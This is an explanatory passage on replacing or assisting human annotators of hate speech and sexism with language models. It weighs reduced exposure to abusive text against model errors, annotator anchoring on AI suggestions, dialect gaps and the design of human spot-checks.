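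Automated labelling reduces how much abuse people read only if the model replaces a person. Two people could label each post, with the model's label used only when they disagree. Labelling 20,000 posts would then take 40,000 readings, instead of 60,000 with three people. If the people and the model are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, 89.6% of the final labels are right, the same as with three people. If the model is right on only 66% of the posts the two people disagree on, the figure falls to 85%.

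Automated labelling can shrink an annotation team without reducing how much abuse each member reads. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), which looks for claims worth fact-checking in hate speech, used four annotators for its fully human approach and two when a language model took part. Halving the team halves the total exposure only if the remaining two read no more than they would have in a team of four.

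### When people check a model's answers

A model could also propose a label for an expert to confirm. This would cut the number of readings from 60,000 to 20,000, but a single expert would read all 4,854 sexist posts, about six times as many as each EDOS annotator did.

The expert may also accept the model's labels too readily. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. In the main experiment, some groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels and a control group did not.

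| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap when all five people had to agree | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

People didn't work faster with the suggestions, although part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. But they felt more confident, and they still followed the suggestions when told that they came from AI.

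Some of the suggestions may have improved the labels, since people can overlook a theme in a long excerpt. But they also changed what the data seemed to show. In the control group, four excerpts received the label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, compared with 19 when people saw text suggestions. GPT-4 also looked more accurate when the researchers scored it against labels from people who had seen its answers. Its average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

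The excerpts weren't abusive, and experts may be harder to sway than crowdworkers. Still, the breast-screening study found a similar but smaller effect among specialists. The remedy is to hide the model's label until the person has answered, just as annotators' votes should be hidden from experts until they have answered.

### Are the remaining posts worse to read?

Posts that a model leaves for people are probably more ambiguous, since models struggle most where people disagree, and may also be more tiring. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale warn that posts a classifier is unsure about may take longer to label and be more challenging or harmful to read, but they didn't measure these effects. A coded insult might require the same kind of effort as the softened comments in *HateBuffer*, which slowed people down.

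It is less clear that the remaining posts are more distressing. Models can often recognise direct threats easily, so a good model could spare people some of the worst material. The errors in EDOS suggest this protection would be incomplete. Threats or incitement made up 9% of the sexist test posts that all ten leading classifiers missed, the same as their share of all sexist posts. Animosity, a category that includes stereotypes and backhanded compliments, made up 41% of the missed posts but 34% of all sexist posts.

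Nobody has compared how people feel after reading posts that are hard for a model to label with how they feel after reading randomly selected posts. A team could test this by giving each annotator one batch of each kind, in random order, and asking about fatigue and mood after each batch. Both batches should contain the same number of abusive posts, so that any difference would come from the difficulty.

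### What models get wrong repeatedly

A model can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, whereas a tired annotator's mistakes are scattered. Hakimi and colleagues tried four combinations of model and settings, and all four labelled far too many comments about border control as hostile, with rates 45 to 63 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers'. A majority vote among the four would not have helped, because they all erred in the same direction.

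Better instructions can fix some errors of this kind. When GPT-5.2 answered one overall question, it labelled 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile. The share fell to 34% when it answered the two separate questions, within a percentage point of the crowdworkers' rate.

The common complaint that models miss implicit abuse now seems to apply more to small trained classifiers than to the latest language models. GPT-5.6 Terra's main fault in MuDAS was over-flagging. A language model that labelled machine-written texts in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) also over-flagged. Its labels matched 86% of the existing human ones, but it wrongly flagged 748 texts as hateful and missed 270 hateful ones.

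Differences between dialects are harder to fix. With the same type of prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra's F1 score in MuDAS was 0.84 for Moroccan Arabic and 0.74 for Egyptian. Fanar, a language model built for Arabic, scored only 0.51 on the Egyptian comments and labelled more than twice as many of them sexist as the annotators did by majority vote. Differences in the share of sexist and contested comments didn't fully explain the gap between the dialects.

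However, *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) reports that models given clear criteria and a few examples could identify human labelling errors in casual and non-mainstream language. The findings may be compatible, because annotators who don't know a dialect also misread it. A model might improve on their labels and still do worse than the native speakers who labelled MuDAS.

### Whose judgement a model replaces

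Critics also worry that models reproduce majority opinion. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) partly supports this, finding that models had difficulty reproducing people's disagreements about offensive tweets, even when asked to predict individual annotators' answers.

Other evidence suggests that models' labels don't consistently match one demographic group's views more than another's. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models' labels with those of human annotators on four tasks. How much the annotators disagreed about a text predicted the models' agreement with them better than demographics did. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2025) examined about 220,000 labels for offensive language. Annotators' race made some difference to how closely models agreed with them, but the difficulty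 of the text and each annotator's sensitivity to offence mattered more.

The first of these papers concludes that models can label social science data "without substantial representational harms", which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. A model could agree equally often with Black and white annotators and still misread the few posts that one group understands better. Its label also doesn't record whether anyone would have objected to it. In a descriptive project, a model's answer cannot replace people's own opinions.

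Using models could also deprive targeted groups of a say in defining abuse. In their guidance on harmful text, Kirk and colleagues cite scholars who argue that people who experience harm are best placed to define it. If a model replaces annotators from a targeted group, the project may lose its only members with that experience.

However, these people could have more influence by writing the rules than by labelling posts one at a time. For one of the political science tasks, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote vague instructions to include clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three coders (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders. Women could define sexism for a model in the same way and let it do most of the reading. They would also need to see the model's mistakes and have the authority to change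 the rules.

### Checking the model with a small human sample

In the worked example, nobody reads the 12,000 posts that the model labels. GPT-5.6 Terra and the trained Arabic models were wrong on 9% to 23% of the MuDAS comments that all three annotators agreed on. At those rates, about 1,100 to 2,800 of the 12,000 labels would be wrong, compared with about 670 that experts changed in EDOS. The error rate should be lower if the model labels only the posts that are easiest for it, but the project has to check this.

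It could draw 600 of the 12,000 posts at random and have three people label each without seeing the model's answer. That adds 1,800 readings, for a total of 25,800, still 57% fewer than 60,000. If the model were wrong on 5% of posts, the estimate of its error rate would have a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, assuming the human labels were right.

A random sample is much worse at finding errors on rare kinds of abuse. In a dataset like EDOS, 600 random posts would include about three backhanded compliments, so a model could mislabel all three without anyone noticing a pattern. The team should add posts that test known weak points, such as dialect, religion and coded insults, and ask people who know those subjects to help choose them. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* recommends comparing at least two reasonable ways of presenting the task to the model, which doesn't require people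 to read more posts.

The people who do these checks need the same protection as any other annotators. Hakimi and colleagues warned their six crowdworkers about the content, let them pause or leave without penalty, and paid them the same however fast they worked. Even if the six had labelled only the test comments and left the rest to GPT-5.2, each would have read about 725 comments, roughly a fifth of them hostile to immigrants.
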